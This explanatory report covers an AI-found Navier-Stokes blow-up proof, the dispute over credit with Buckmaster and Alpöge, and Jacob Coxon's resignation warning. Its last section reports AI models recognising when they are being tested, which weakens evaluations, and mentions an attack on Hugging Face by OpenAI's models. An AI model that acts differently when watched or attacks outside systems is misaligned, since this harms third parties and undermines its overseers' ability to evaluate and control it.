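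Suppose a flow turned itself into a half-size copy, then a quarter-size copy, and so on. At each stage, the speed would double and the energy needed would halve. If the first stage took one second, the next would take a quarter of a second, then a sixteenth, and infinitely many stages would take only 4/3 seconds in total. The energy limit doesn't rule this out, though that doesn't prove that a flow behaves this way. In two dimensions, the squared speed rises by the same factor as the area shrinks, so the smaller copy needs as much energy as the original. Mathematicians have known for decades that two-dimensional flows stay smooth.

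Terence Tao had already constructed a blow-up for an altered, "averaged" version of the equations that keeps the original's energy balance. A proof that fluids always stay smooth would therefore need more than an energy argument. Even so, few expected a blow-up in the real equations. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," the Spanish mathematician Diego Córdoba told Quanta Magazine, although many believed in one for the Euler equations.

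### The four options and what OpenAI proved

Fefferman offered four statements, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. They differ in the space the fluid fills and in whether a force may act on the fluid.

| Option | Space | Outside force | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite in all directions | None | Every smooth starting flow has a smooth solution with limited energy for all time |
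| B | Periodic: the flow repeats in every direction, like a wallpaper pattern | None | Every smooth starting flow has a smooth solution for all time |
| C | Infinite in all directions | Smooth force allowed | For some starting flow and some force, no smooth solution with limited energy lasts for all time |
| D | Periodic | Smooth force allowed | For some starting flow and some force, no smooth solution lasts for all time |

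In infinite space, the starting flow and the force must also fade quickly at large distances, which rules out a breakdown that originates far away.

OpenAI proved C and D. It released the 166-page paper *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* with the announcement. The paper's main theorem states that for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting in a bounded region for a limited time, that sets a resting fluid in motion. The flow stays smooth until time 1. Its energy stays bounded, but its maximum speed grows without bound as time 1 approaches.

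The proof also rules out a better-behaved solution with the same force. Any smooth solution with limited energy would have to match OpenAI's flow at every moment before time 1, so its speed would also grow without limit and it could not continue smoothly, which gives option C. Because the moving fluid stays within a bounded region, copying it into each cell of a repeating pattern gives option D.

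Options A and B remain open. A and C could both be true, despite looking like opposites, because A concerns fluids with no outside force and C allows one. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), which reuses OpenAI's coordinates to study a different flow, describes the unforced options as "untouched".

How much this matters depends on what one thought the problem was. Scientific American called forcing "the often-ignored piece of the Clay problem", and the proof does not answer the question for anyone who pictured a fluid with no external force. But the official wording allowed a force from the start. Fefferman wrote that he chose the four options to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem, and he told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

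OpenAI also proved, in a separate 57-page manuscript, that a fluid without friction can blow up with no force applied to it. A fluid with friction can blow up under a well-chosen force, but nobody yet knows whether it can without one.

### How the construction works

Any flow solves the Navier-Stokes equations for some force, because one can put its velocity and pressure into the equations and define the force as whatever remains. A blow-up is easy to produce this way if the force may become infinite too, but then the infinity has been assumed from the start. The agents had to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force and all its derivatives stay finite. The separate terms of the equations all grow without limit, so they have to cancel almost perfectly.

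The paper starts with a whirlpool around a vertical axis. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and escapes along it, upwards and downwards, because an incompressible fluid cannot pile up in the middle. As a parcel of fluid moves inward it spins faster, like a skater pulling in her arms. Friction carries some of the rotation back out, but the inflow brings in enough to keep the speed rising.

The central part of the whirlpool, the core, gets smaller as it speeds up. Let τ be the time remaining until the blow-up, and h a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The paper gives these proportions:

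- The core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2).
- Its height shrinks like τ^(1/2−h), slightly more slowly, so the core becomes a thinner and thinner column.
- Its speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h).
- Its energy shrinks like τ^(1/2−3h).

With h = 0.005, once the remaining time has fallen by a factor of 10,000, the core is 100 times narrower and about 95 times shorter, and it moves about 105 times faster. Its energy has fallen by a factor of about 87. This is nearly the zoom described above, in which the flow repeats itself at ever smaller scales.

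The small departure from an exact zoom helps avoid a known obstacle. Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák had proved that an unforced flow stays smooth if the cube of its speed, added up over space, stays bounded. An exact zoom leaves this total unchanged. In OpenAI's core, the total grows like τ^(−4h), extremely slowly but without limit.

So far the construction fails because momentum does not balance in the ring-shaped zone where the fast core has to join the calmer fluid outside. To hold the flow together there, the outside force would have to become infinite.

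The agents made the fluid supply the missing push by adding pulses, fine ripples that run all the way around the ring. In some parts of a pulse, fluid moves outward while rotating slightly faster than its surroundings, and in others it moves inward while rotating slightly slower. These motions average to zero around the ring, but sending out faster fluid and bringing in slower fluid both carry rotation outward, just as 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1) both equal 1. The pulses thus move momentum from one place to another without changing the average flow.

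The ring zone lacks both rotational and vertical momentum, in amounts that vary from place to place. The paper uses two families of pulses that carry the two in different proportions. Each family's strength enters as a square and cannot be negative, so the required mixture must lie between the proportions the two families carry. The paper adjusts the underlying whirlpool to meet this condition, partly by adding a slight asymmetry between the upward and downward flow.

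The outside force only starts each pulse, at an exponentially small size. The pulse then grows by drawing energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid. This difference also stretches the ripples and makes them finer, until friction overtakes the growth and the pulse fades. New pulses follow on ever smaller scales as the blow-up approaches.

The pulses cancel the worst of the imbalance, but they also disturb the whirlpool and each other, which leaves smaller errors. The paper corrects these, then corrects the still smaller errors that result, and so on without end. A number in the proof measures how quickly the remaining error fades near the point of blow-up. It starts at 1/5 and rises by 1/10 with every cycle, so it grows without limit. Once all the corrections are added, the error and all its derivatives vanish at the critical point faster than any power of the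 distance. The remaining error is the smooth force that the theorem requires.

Finally, the paper confines the flow to a bounded region. Beyond the ring, the fluid circles the axis and slows down with distance, which requires no outside force. Adding only a little more smooth force can reduce this outer flow to zero.

Options A and B do not follow because the force adds new seeds up to the moment of blow-up, and a fluid left alone would have to produce them from its own motion. Years earlier, and without AI, Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the strategy of combining ever finer layers under an outside force, but the layers in their solutions added up to a force that was not smooth.

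### How the agents found the proof

The run began on Tuesday 1 September, after OpenAI's researchers heard that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reported that the company had its new internal model try all six open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher.

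In its announcement, OpenAI described a system of agents divided into groups. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. For Navier-Stokes, staff asked some groups to prove options A and B and others to prove C and D, so the system worked toward both possible answers at once.

Staff also set the agents some problems they considered easier, including whether a fluid without friction, which the Euler equations describe, can blow up with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents worked on this for about 50 hours and found that it can, which surprised OpenAI. Its researchers then judged Navier-Stokes the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler result to work from.

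People chose the problem and continued to direct the effort while the agents did the mathematics. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the rest. The group that succeeded had received ideas this way and had around 10,000 agents working at once. Partway through, OpenAI also switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further.

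The agents had their proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. The run began on Tuesday, so it must have started after about 8 am that day and finished by about 4 pm on Saturday. The agents were still working when OpenAI launched Astra on Thursday 3 September, and they could not have had the Euler result before about 10 am that day. Once they had it, they took at most about 38 hours to finish the Navier-Stokes proof.

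OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean and check it, which took 17 more hours and ended on Sunday.

OpenAI described the model that found the proof as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The company said the model's benchmark performance was unprecedented and still improving during training, but it gave no scores. It also did not report giving Astra the same problem with the same number of agents and the same hints, so it is unclear how much of the success came from a better model and how much from running 10,000 copies of it.

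### What the run cost

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would total 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of nonstop work by a single agent. This is an upper limit because the large group did not start at full size. If 10,000 agents worked only after the Euler result, the total would be closer to 380,000 agent-hours.

*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI executives, on a call with reporters, put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, told Quanta Magazine that he estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. A total of $3 million would mean at least $3.40 per agent-hour, and $5 million at least $5.70. If the work took 380,000 agent-hours, those figures would be about $8 and $13.

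The number of tokens the agents wrote gives a rough check on the cost. OpenAI counted about 130 billion output tokens for Navier-Stokes and about 300 billion for all the problems it tried. At Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens, 130 billion would cost a customer $6.5 million, before any charge for input. OpenAI's own computing costs less than its list price, but a model stronger than Astra may cost more to run, so "several million" is believable. Over 880,000 agent-hours, the 130 billion tokens average about 41 a second per agent.

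The Navier-Stokes run cost more than the $1 million prize for solving the problem, whereas the ten results that OpenAI published in August cost about $2,000 in total.

### Checks on the proof

OpenAI released the Lean files with the paper, so anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the check. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* said this "removes the need to take the company's word for the mathematics". Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" correctness.

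People still have to confirm that the Lean files prove the right theorem. The description of the files in OpenAI's public repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, closely matches Fefferman's wording. The files prove that, for every positive viscosity, some smooth starting flow and force allow no smooth solution for all time. They cover both infinite space, where a solution must also have limited energy, and the periodic case, which has no such condition. Fefferman's statement of all four options is less than a page long, so a specialist can compare it with the theorem in the Lean files without reading the 166-page argument.

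Cook (2026), a mathematical consultant, wrote in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that the speed of the Lean check deserved more attention than it got. He assumed that a page of research takes 20 times as much work to formalise as a page of an undergraduate textbook, and estimated that OpenAI's paper would take 132,800 person-hours. OpenAI needed 17 hours. Cook called this a fall in cost of four orders of magnitude, but he was comparing hours of human labour with hours on the clock. OpenAI did not say how many agents shared the work or what they cost. The gain in speed is very large even if Cook's estimate is ten times too high.

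Other mathematicians soon used the result. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) shrank OpenAI's solution and inserted it into other smooth flows. They showed that changing the force on any such flow can make it blow up, even with the same starting velocity. The change can be arbitrarily small, provided its size is measured in a way that does not give too much weight to fine detail.

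The zoom explains why this works. A λ-fold zoom multiplies the force by λ³, but the force acts in a much smaller region for a much shorter time. The simplest way to measure its overall size is to square it, add up over space, take the square root and add up over time. The zoom multiplies this total by 1/√λ, so a fourfold zoom halves the total needed for the blow-up. Measures that give more weight to fine detail shrink more slowly, and beyond a limit that Cao and colleagues found exactly, they do not shrink at all. Their theorem means that more than one peculiar force can produce OpenAI's blow-up, although such forces may still be very hard to create in a laboratory.

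A longer work in two parts goes over the construction. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), from September, deals with the shrinking whirlpool and the imbalance around it. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), from November, deals with the pulses that correct the imbalance. *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* (2026), from October, covers the frictionless case and cites OpenAI's Euler manuscript section by section. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), also from October, covers fluid seeping through a porous material such as sand.

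Cao and colleagues had good reason to check OpenAI's proof, because their theorem depends on it, though none of these papers is a referee's report. The new work also gives mathematicians other ways to approach the proof, which few would choose to read in full.

### The Clay prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) requires even a correct proof to appear in a suitable publication, normally a refereed journal of worldwide repute, before it can win the million dollars. The proof must then withstand at least two years of examination and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. The Institute decides only then whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, to study it in detail.

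OpenAI's choice of options C and D is no obstacle, because the rules treat a Navier-Stokes proof the same way in either direction. They also require an answer to the official problem as written, which allows an external force.

The publication requirement is harder to meet. On 12 September there was no refereed verification, according to *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls*, and in November *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* still cited the proof as a manuscript. The two-year waiting period starts on publication, so even if a journal had printed the paper in December 2026, the earliest possible award would have been in December 2028. The Institute can relax its conditions on where a solution appears if experts advise that it is probably correct, but the two-year wait would still apply.

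The Institute's rules also made a quick verdict unlikely. It does not accept direct submissions, and it refuses all requests to recognise the status of a proposed solution. It keeps its deliberations private for at least 50 years. It can decline to give a prize if it cannot settle who deserves the credit, and it can include people who did earlier work in an award. The rules provide for paying a person or several solvers and do not mention AI.

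OpenAI said on the day of the announcement that it did not intend to claim the prize and had released the proof to report on its models' progress. The Institute takes no applications for the prize and selects solutions itself, but OpenAI can keep the proof out of contention by never submitting the paper to a journal.

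## The dispute over credit for the proof

Just before midnight on 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a four-page statement about his dealings with OpenAI, along with papers he had written with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He alleged that OpenAI had started work only after hearing of the pair's progress, and that one of its researchers had wanted Alpöge left off a paper because of his employer. As The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* pointed out, OpenAI then described its result on a call with reporters before releasing the proof, while anyone could already run the pair's Lean files.

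Mathematicians had also complained about OpenAI a month earlier. On 6 August, Howlett's article *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported objections to the ten results the company had just published. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that one of them, on sphere packing, relied on his 2016 paper. "They are running roughshod over the work of others who came before them," he said, in a remark that eChai Ventures reprinted. OpenAI promised updates in line with academic practice.

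### Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme

Both AI efforts built on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that needs no computer in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. Most specialists came to rely on computers, much as Thomas Hou and Guo Luo did in 2013 when they found signs of a blow-up by simulating a frictionless fluid in a cylinder.

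The method builds a flow from infinitely many layers, each with finer ripples than the last. Laín-Sanclemente (2026) describes the steps in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades*. An outside force introduces a faint new layer, and the previous layer makes it grow. The process then repeats with a finer layer. Each round takes much less time than the one before, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.

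Suppose each layer moves at a tenth of the speed of the previous one but has ripples 100 times finer. The speed then changes ten times more sharply from one point to the next. With infinitely many such layers, the fluid's rate of rotation becomes infinite at one point, even though its speed stays limited. In a fluid without friction, that counts as a blow-up.

The force also corrects the errors left by each layer, which solves the equations only approximately. This makes an almost hopeless problem manageable, but infinitely many small corrections can add up to a force that is not smooth. In 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa proved a blow-up for the Euler equations with a force that was differentiable once but not twice, whereas the Millennium problem requires a smooth force. Laín-Sanclemente describes how to fix this by adding smaller layers that cancel the roughest part of the force, and repeating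 this step more and more often as the blow-up approaches.

### What Buckmaster and Alpöge proved

Buckmaster and Alpöge took up the programme about a year before the dispute. They proved that a smooth force can cause a blow-up in three systems: fluid seeping through a porous material, the Boussinesq equations (for a fluid with slight density differences, which gravity moves unevenly) and the three-dimensional Euler equations. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published a porous-media blow-up with a smooth source in 2024. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), which Buckmaster and Alpöge wrote with Matei Coiculescu, extends that result to a force that stays smooth in both space and time right up to the blow-up.

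The pair used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mainly with the GPT-5.6 Sol model. They also used Astra towards the end, but only to write up and check their arguments. Buckmaster said that the collaboration was purely personal, with no official involvement by either man's employer, and that he paid for his group's tools from his research funds.

Progress was slow for most of the year, and the porous media result came first. The pair obtained the Boussinesq and Euler results on 15 August and verified them in Lean on 22 August. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". They had hoped to spend weeks making the proofs readable but published early because of the dispute. Buckmaster apologised that the Euler paper was "AI slop".

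They had not solved the Millennium problem. They believed they had also proved blow-up for a version of Navier-Stokes with weaker friction, but the Lean check of that proof was unfinished. Terence Tao, who had read the papers before their release, called the published results "a remarkable achievement" and saw no reason in principle why the method could not extend to the full Navier-Stokes equations.

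### Buckmaster's account of 3 to 7 September

By Thursday 3 September, people were saying that Anthropic had solved a major problem, and Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about the pair's work to OpenAI. Buckmaster emailed a prominent mathematician at OpenAI to say that the rumour was probably about him, that the project was personal, and that he and Alpöge would soon publish a paper with its formal check. He did not say which problem they had solved. The mathematician replied the same day, offered computing power and said that details would help "to avoid competing here".

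Buckmaster suggested talking the following week. OpenAI asked to meet on Friday, but he again suggested the following week. On Sunday 6 September, after another request, he spoke twice with the mathematician and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research. Alpöge joined neither call.

They told Buckmaster that an internal model had proved a blow-up for Navier-Stokes with a smooth force. He and Alpöge had quietly chosen the same route to the prize problem, and he knew of almost nobody else working on it. "When I heard 'forced,' it was a bright red flag," he wrote. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the proof needed "very little human input", but during the calls Buckmaster learned that a team had been working on the problem and had tried easier problems first. OpenAI's chronology later confirmed both points.

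Buckmaster also asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt. After some delay, he wrote, the company's researchers agreed that it was in the previous few days, after information about the pair's work had reached them. He then asked whether the model had trained on, or had access to, the Codex sessions where he and Alpöge had put all their drafts. They told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer.

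According to Buckmaster, OpenAI made two offers:

- He and Alpöge would publish their Euler result, and OpenAI would publish its Navier-Stokes result the next day.
- After publishing the Euler result, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting the Navier-Stokes result and crediting OpenAI's model with it.

He wrote that Bubeck twice asked that Alpöge be removed as an author and complained that everything would be simple if Alpöge did not work at Anthropic. Buckmaster turned down both offers. When he said he would go public if OpenAI released its result this way, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck asked to speak again on Monday. Buckmaster did not answer, and published that night.

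His statement was more careful than many of the posts about it. He wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not know how the model had found it or whether it had used the pair's data. "I am not accusing anyone of anything," he added. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that he also called for an independent investigation into how OpenAI's work began.

### OpenAI's account

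OpenAI said it contacted the pair after finishing its Lean check on 6 September, because the rumour had led it to believe they had also solved Navier-Stokes. It said it wanted to release the results together and recognise their priority, and that it learned only in those talks that they had solved the forced Euler problem. OpenAI offered to show them all its prompts and, later, the proof. It acknowledged that they were first on forced Euler, and denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of their work before it was public.

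The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* summarised the account Bubeck posted on X on 8 September. He confirmed that a circulating screenshot showed his first message to Alpöge, in which he wrote, "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan." Bubeck said he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge as an author of his own work. The talks had covered making Buckmaster lead author of a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and Bubeck thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of the rewrite. He had also considered lending the pair OpenAI's internal model, but did not know how to do so when one of them worked for a competitor.

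Bubeck admitted making the remark about Buckmaster's career. He said it came after "a litany of slander" and a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that he took it back at once. "I deeply apologize for this extremely poor choice of words," he wrote. Sam Altman wrote that everyone at OpenAI had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout". He said the company had offered to let the pair publish first and to suggest that they receive the prize.

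The two accounts of the authorship dispute are closer than the headlines implied. Both men say that Bubeck objected to Alpöge because he worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster did not specify which paper Bubeck meant, but the only paper he describes OpenAI offering him was about OpenAI's own proof. Live Science reported that both offers required dropping Alpöge, but Buckmaster described no such condition on the first. Alpöge, who said he overheard a loud conversation in the hallway, wrote that "a millennium prize was offered if i'd just be removed from the paper". He added that he did not care about being an author on that step and would have been happy to collaborate.

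The accounts differ more on whether Alpöge was acting independently of Anthropic. Bubeck said the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models for the Euler proof. Buckmaster listed Claude among their tools without giving a version. In November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026) thanked Anthropic "for supporting the collaboration from which this paper grew" in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*. The support may have begun after September and would not prove that the company directed the earlier work, but it makes Bubeck's reluctance to treat Alpöge as an ordinary academic easier to understand.

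OpenAI's chronology leaves out Buckmaster's email of 3 September and the reply. If he quoted them correctly, a mathematician at OpenAI knew two days before the agents finished that the company might be competing with Buckmaster. Bubeck himself said Alpöge had contacted an OpenAI employee on Wednesday 2 September.

### Who had the idea

The origin of the strategy is largely undisputed. Buckmaster credited its basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Fefferman called the two men the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said OpenAI's solution followed a closely related strategy by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Laín-Sanclemente, who has written papers with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, lists OpenAI among those who have used the layer method.

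The paper cites the work of the three mathematicians whose approach OpenAI's agents extended. The company's public announcement mentioned the 10,000 agents but none of the mathematicians. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that he and Córdoba would have liked to finish the work themselves, but that he was "very happy" for Buckmaster.

Accounts differ on how close OpenAI's proof is to the pair's work. Altman said the approaches "appear to be different". Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's, while Bubeck said the model solved the Euler problem by totally different means. Bubeck and the magazine could both be right, because OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result needs an outside force and its Euler result does not.

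A shared strategy does not show that OpenAI copied from Buckmaster and Alpöge. The Madrid papers were public, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI also assigned agents to all four versions of the Navier-Stokes problem, so some would have worked on the forced versions even if nobody at the company had known those versions were promising.

### What the rumour gave away

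OpenAI and Altman acknowledged that a rumour prompted the effort. Altman wrote that the company had seen the online rumours about Anthropic and was "curious if ours could do it too". It remains unclear whether anyone at OpenAI also heard which method the pair were using. Buckmaster suspected that someone had, because he did not think a model would arrive at the forced route in a few days from the problem statement alone.

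The version of the rumour that spread in public was too inaccurate to have helped much. Andrew Curran, who writes about AI for a large audience, "predicted" on X that Claude had solved Navier-Stokes, and the post drew 3.4 million views over a weekend. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, tried to find the source. Every OpenAI employee he could trace had heard the story from someone else at OpenAI. Glazer learned that the original rumour was that Claude had proved that both Navier-Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, were true. Anyone who believed that would have looked for a proof that fluids always stay smooth, the opposite of what OpenAI found.

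Someone could still have passed on a more accurate tip privately. The economist Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto wrote that OpenAI's AI had pursued a path "partly based on rumors of a strategy that might work", but he thought it unfair to suggest that OpenAI had trained on the pair's sessions. OpenAI's staff kept sending new prompts during the run, after Buckmaster and Alpöge had each been in touch. The prompts and internal messages from 1 to 5 September would show whether anyone steered the agents towards the pair's method.

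Even a false rumour that an AI model has just solved a problem can be useful to competitors, because those who believe it have reason to think the problem is within reach and worth spending millions of dollars on. Willison compared this to computer security, where word that a program has an unknown flaw can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it.

### Whether OpenAI used the pair's Codex sessions

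A model could have benefited from the pair's drafts in two ways. A person or an agent could have looked them up during the run, or OpenAI could have included them in the model's training data.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live access to the web. Nobody has published evidence against these claims, but outsiders cannot check them without OpenAI's records. Brown also acknowledged that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on models in public use, not during evaluations.

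OpenAI changed its answer about training within two days. In its announcement on 8 September, it said that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. De-identifying data means removing names and other personal details, which would do little to hide a new mathematical argument. On the evening of 9 September, OpenAI told the New York Times that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have affected the model, through training or otherwise. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reported that OpenAI called such an effect "impossible".

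The second statement covers the most important period, including the breakthrough of 15 August. It does not cover the earlier months of the roughly year-long project, or anything Alpöge typed. OpenAI may have checked its records overnight and found that it could exclude those two months. In that case, the first statement could still be true of older data.

Buckmaster took a harder position after reading OpenAI's announcement. He noted that training of the new model began on 28 August, after he and Alpöge had found their result, and took this as an admission that the company had used data from that period. "Is it ethical to use customer's data to try to scoop their customer?" he asked. But the start date of a training run does not show when the company collected the data, so the pair's drafts may or may not have been included.

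Alpöge credited OpenAI with "straight coming clean" about the data. He started reading the Navier-Stokes proof that day and thought it resembled an unpublished Euler proof of his and Buckmaster's more than the one they had just published. They had nicknamed the unpublished proof's approach "smooth criminale", apparently after the Craik-Criminale waves that their November paper uses to prove an Euler blow-up without any outside force. Craik and Criminale described these waves in 1986, so a model could have found them in the literature rather than in the unpublished drafts.

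The type of account the pair used also matters, but neither side has made clear which it was. According to Axios, OpenAI says that it does not train on enterprise customers' inputs by default and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. The Next Web listed what would settle the question: the products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and the agents' logs.

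No independent process had tested the competing accounts by 10 September, and none appears to have done so by early December. The two sides do not appear to have reached a settlement either. The November paper by Alpöge and colleagues lists Buckmaster's September statement among its 55 references but nothing by OpenAI, even though the company had announced an Euler blow-up without outside force two months earlier.

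### Mathematicians' reactions and the loss of trust

Many mathematicians admired the result but disliked how it came about. The European Mathematical Society joined in "admiration and celebration" but called OpenAI's use of a model that others could not access a major problem for open science. Voss reported that the 25 Fields medallists who wrote to AI companies on 11 September criticised them for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and the sharing of mathematical understanding. Tao proposed that AI companies compete to announce new mathematical insights instead of solutions.

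Tao also worried about secrecy. He wrote that "even the rumor of someone working on a massive problem" could now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project had reached its potential. Mathematicians would then have reason to stop sharing promising ideas. A young researcher who mentions a half-finished method at a conference has always risked being beaten to the result by a faster colleague, but OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours where a colleague used to need months.

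Axios described the central question as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Some people had already decided they could not. Joseph Perla, who runs the software company TrustedRouter, told Axios that AI labs "read your chats and copy ideas" every day, a much stronger accusation than Buckmaster's.

Researchers can reduce the training risk by using an account whose data the company says it does not train on, but they still have to trust the company, and no privacy setting protects them from a rumour. They also depend on the AI company to explain how it reached a result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released 372 more mathematical results in October, it included the prompts its staff had used for only ten. An outside mathematician who suspected that OpenAI had pointed its model towards someone's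 unpublished idea could not check the prompts for the other 362.

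## Jacob Coxon's resignation and extinction warning

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field.

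Coxon had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal profile, reports that he studied mathematics at Cambridge, won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and traded energy before joining OpenAI in 2023. A former colleague, Will DePue, described his job as "building the brain", which other people then teach how to behave. Coxon's first-hand experience was therefore in making models more capable rather than in making them safe.

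He moved to Anthropic in May 2026, partly because he thought the company was more open about the dangers, and left after four months. He had considered switching to safety research, but said that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race".

### What Coxon wrote and what he left out

Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an interview before he posted, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* noted. His account on X had fewer than 100 followers. He posted just after 8 pm New York time (the post's ID number encodes the time), nearly seven hours after OpenAI announced the proof.

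Coxon did not mention the proof, GPT-6 Astra or the declarations of AGI in his thread, which Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reprinted. He came closest when he wrote that AI systems would soon "revolutionize any field overnight", but he did not single out mathematics. His quoted remarks in the Journal interview, republished by To Vima, and in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) do not refer to these events either. The Journal's article mentions AGI, but in the reporter's words.

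Coxon told Wired that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had helped spur him to speak, according to Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. He was further alarmed in late August, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the attack was worse than people had first understood. Coxon did not connect his resignation to the Navier-Stokes proof, so people who cite the two as a single warning are making that connection themselves.

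In an interview for CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, Coxon said AI was safe for people to use today but could threaten humanity as it became more powerful.

### The argument step by step

Coxon's case comes down to three claims and a conclusion:

1. AI companies are racing to build superintelligence that improves itself.
2. Nobody knows how to control such a system.
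3. Competition stops any one company from slowing down.
4. Someone may therefore soon build a superintelligence that nobody controls, and it could kill everyone.

The self-improvement in the first claim is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better and faster. Coxon told the Journal that many of his colleagues now use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the period leading up to it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that self-improvement was happening faster than the company had thought. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI research.

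How far self-improvement would go is much less certain. A model that designs better models still needs chips, electricity and time for each training run, so progress could level off before reaching superintelligence. Coxon assumed it would not, because "progress is not slowing".

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, supported Coxon's point about control, writing in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Testing does not make up for this, because models often recognise when they are being tested. Coxon told Axios that this was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". According to the AI newsletter Transformer, Astra, for example, referred to being tested in its written reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this made Apollo's tests less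 useful. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning "has no good substitute now".

The claim about competition explains why people who fear the technology keep building it. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Suppose a company puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent if it and its rival both race, 25 percent if it drops out and leaves a more careless rival to continue, and 5 percent if both stop. It will keep going as long as it expects its rival to, even though stopping together would be safer for both.

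With these numbers, a trustworthy agreement would end the race, and Coxon was optimistic about coordination. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more viable. He suggested that preventing a global race might require countries to temporarily ban making models more capable. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had failed to tell people what to do about the danger. Coxon had named a remedy, but he did not explain who would enforce it.

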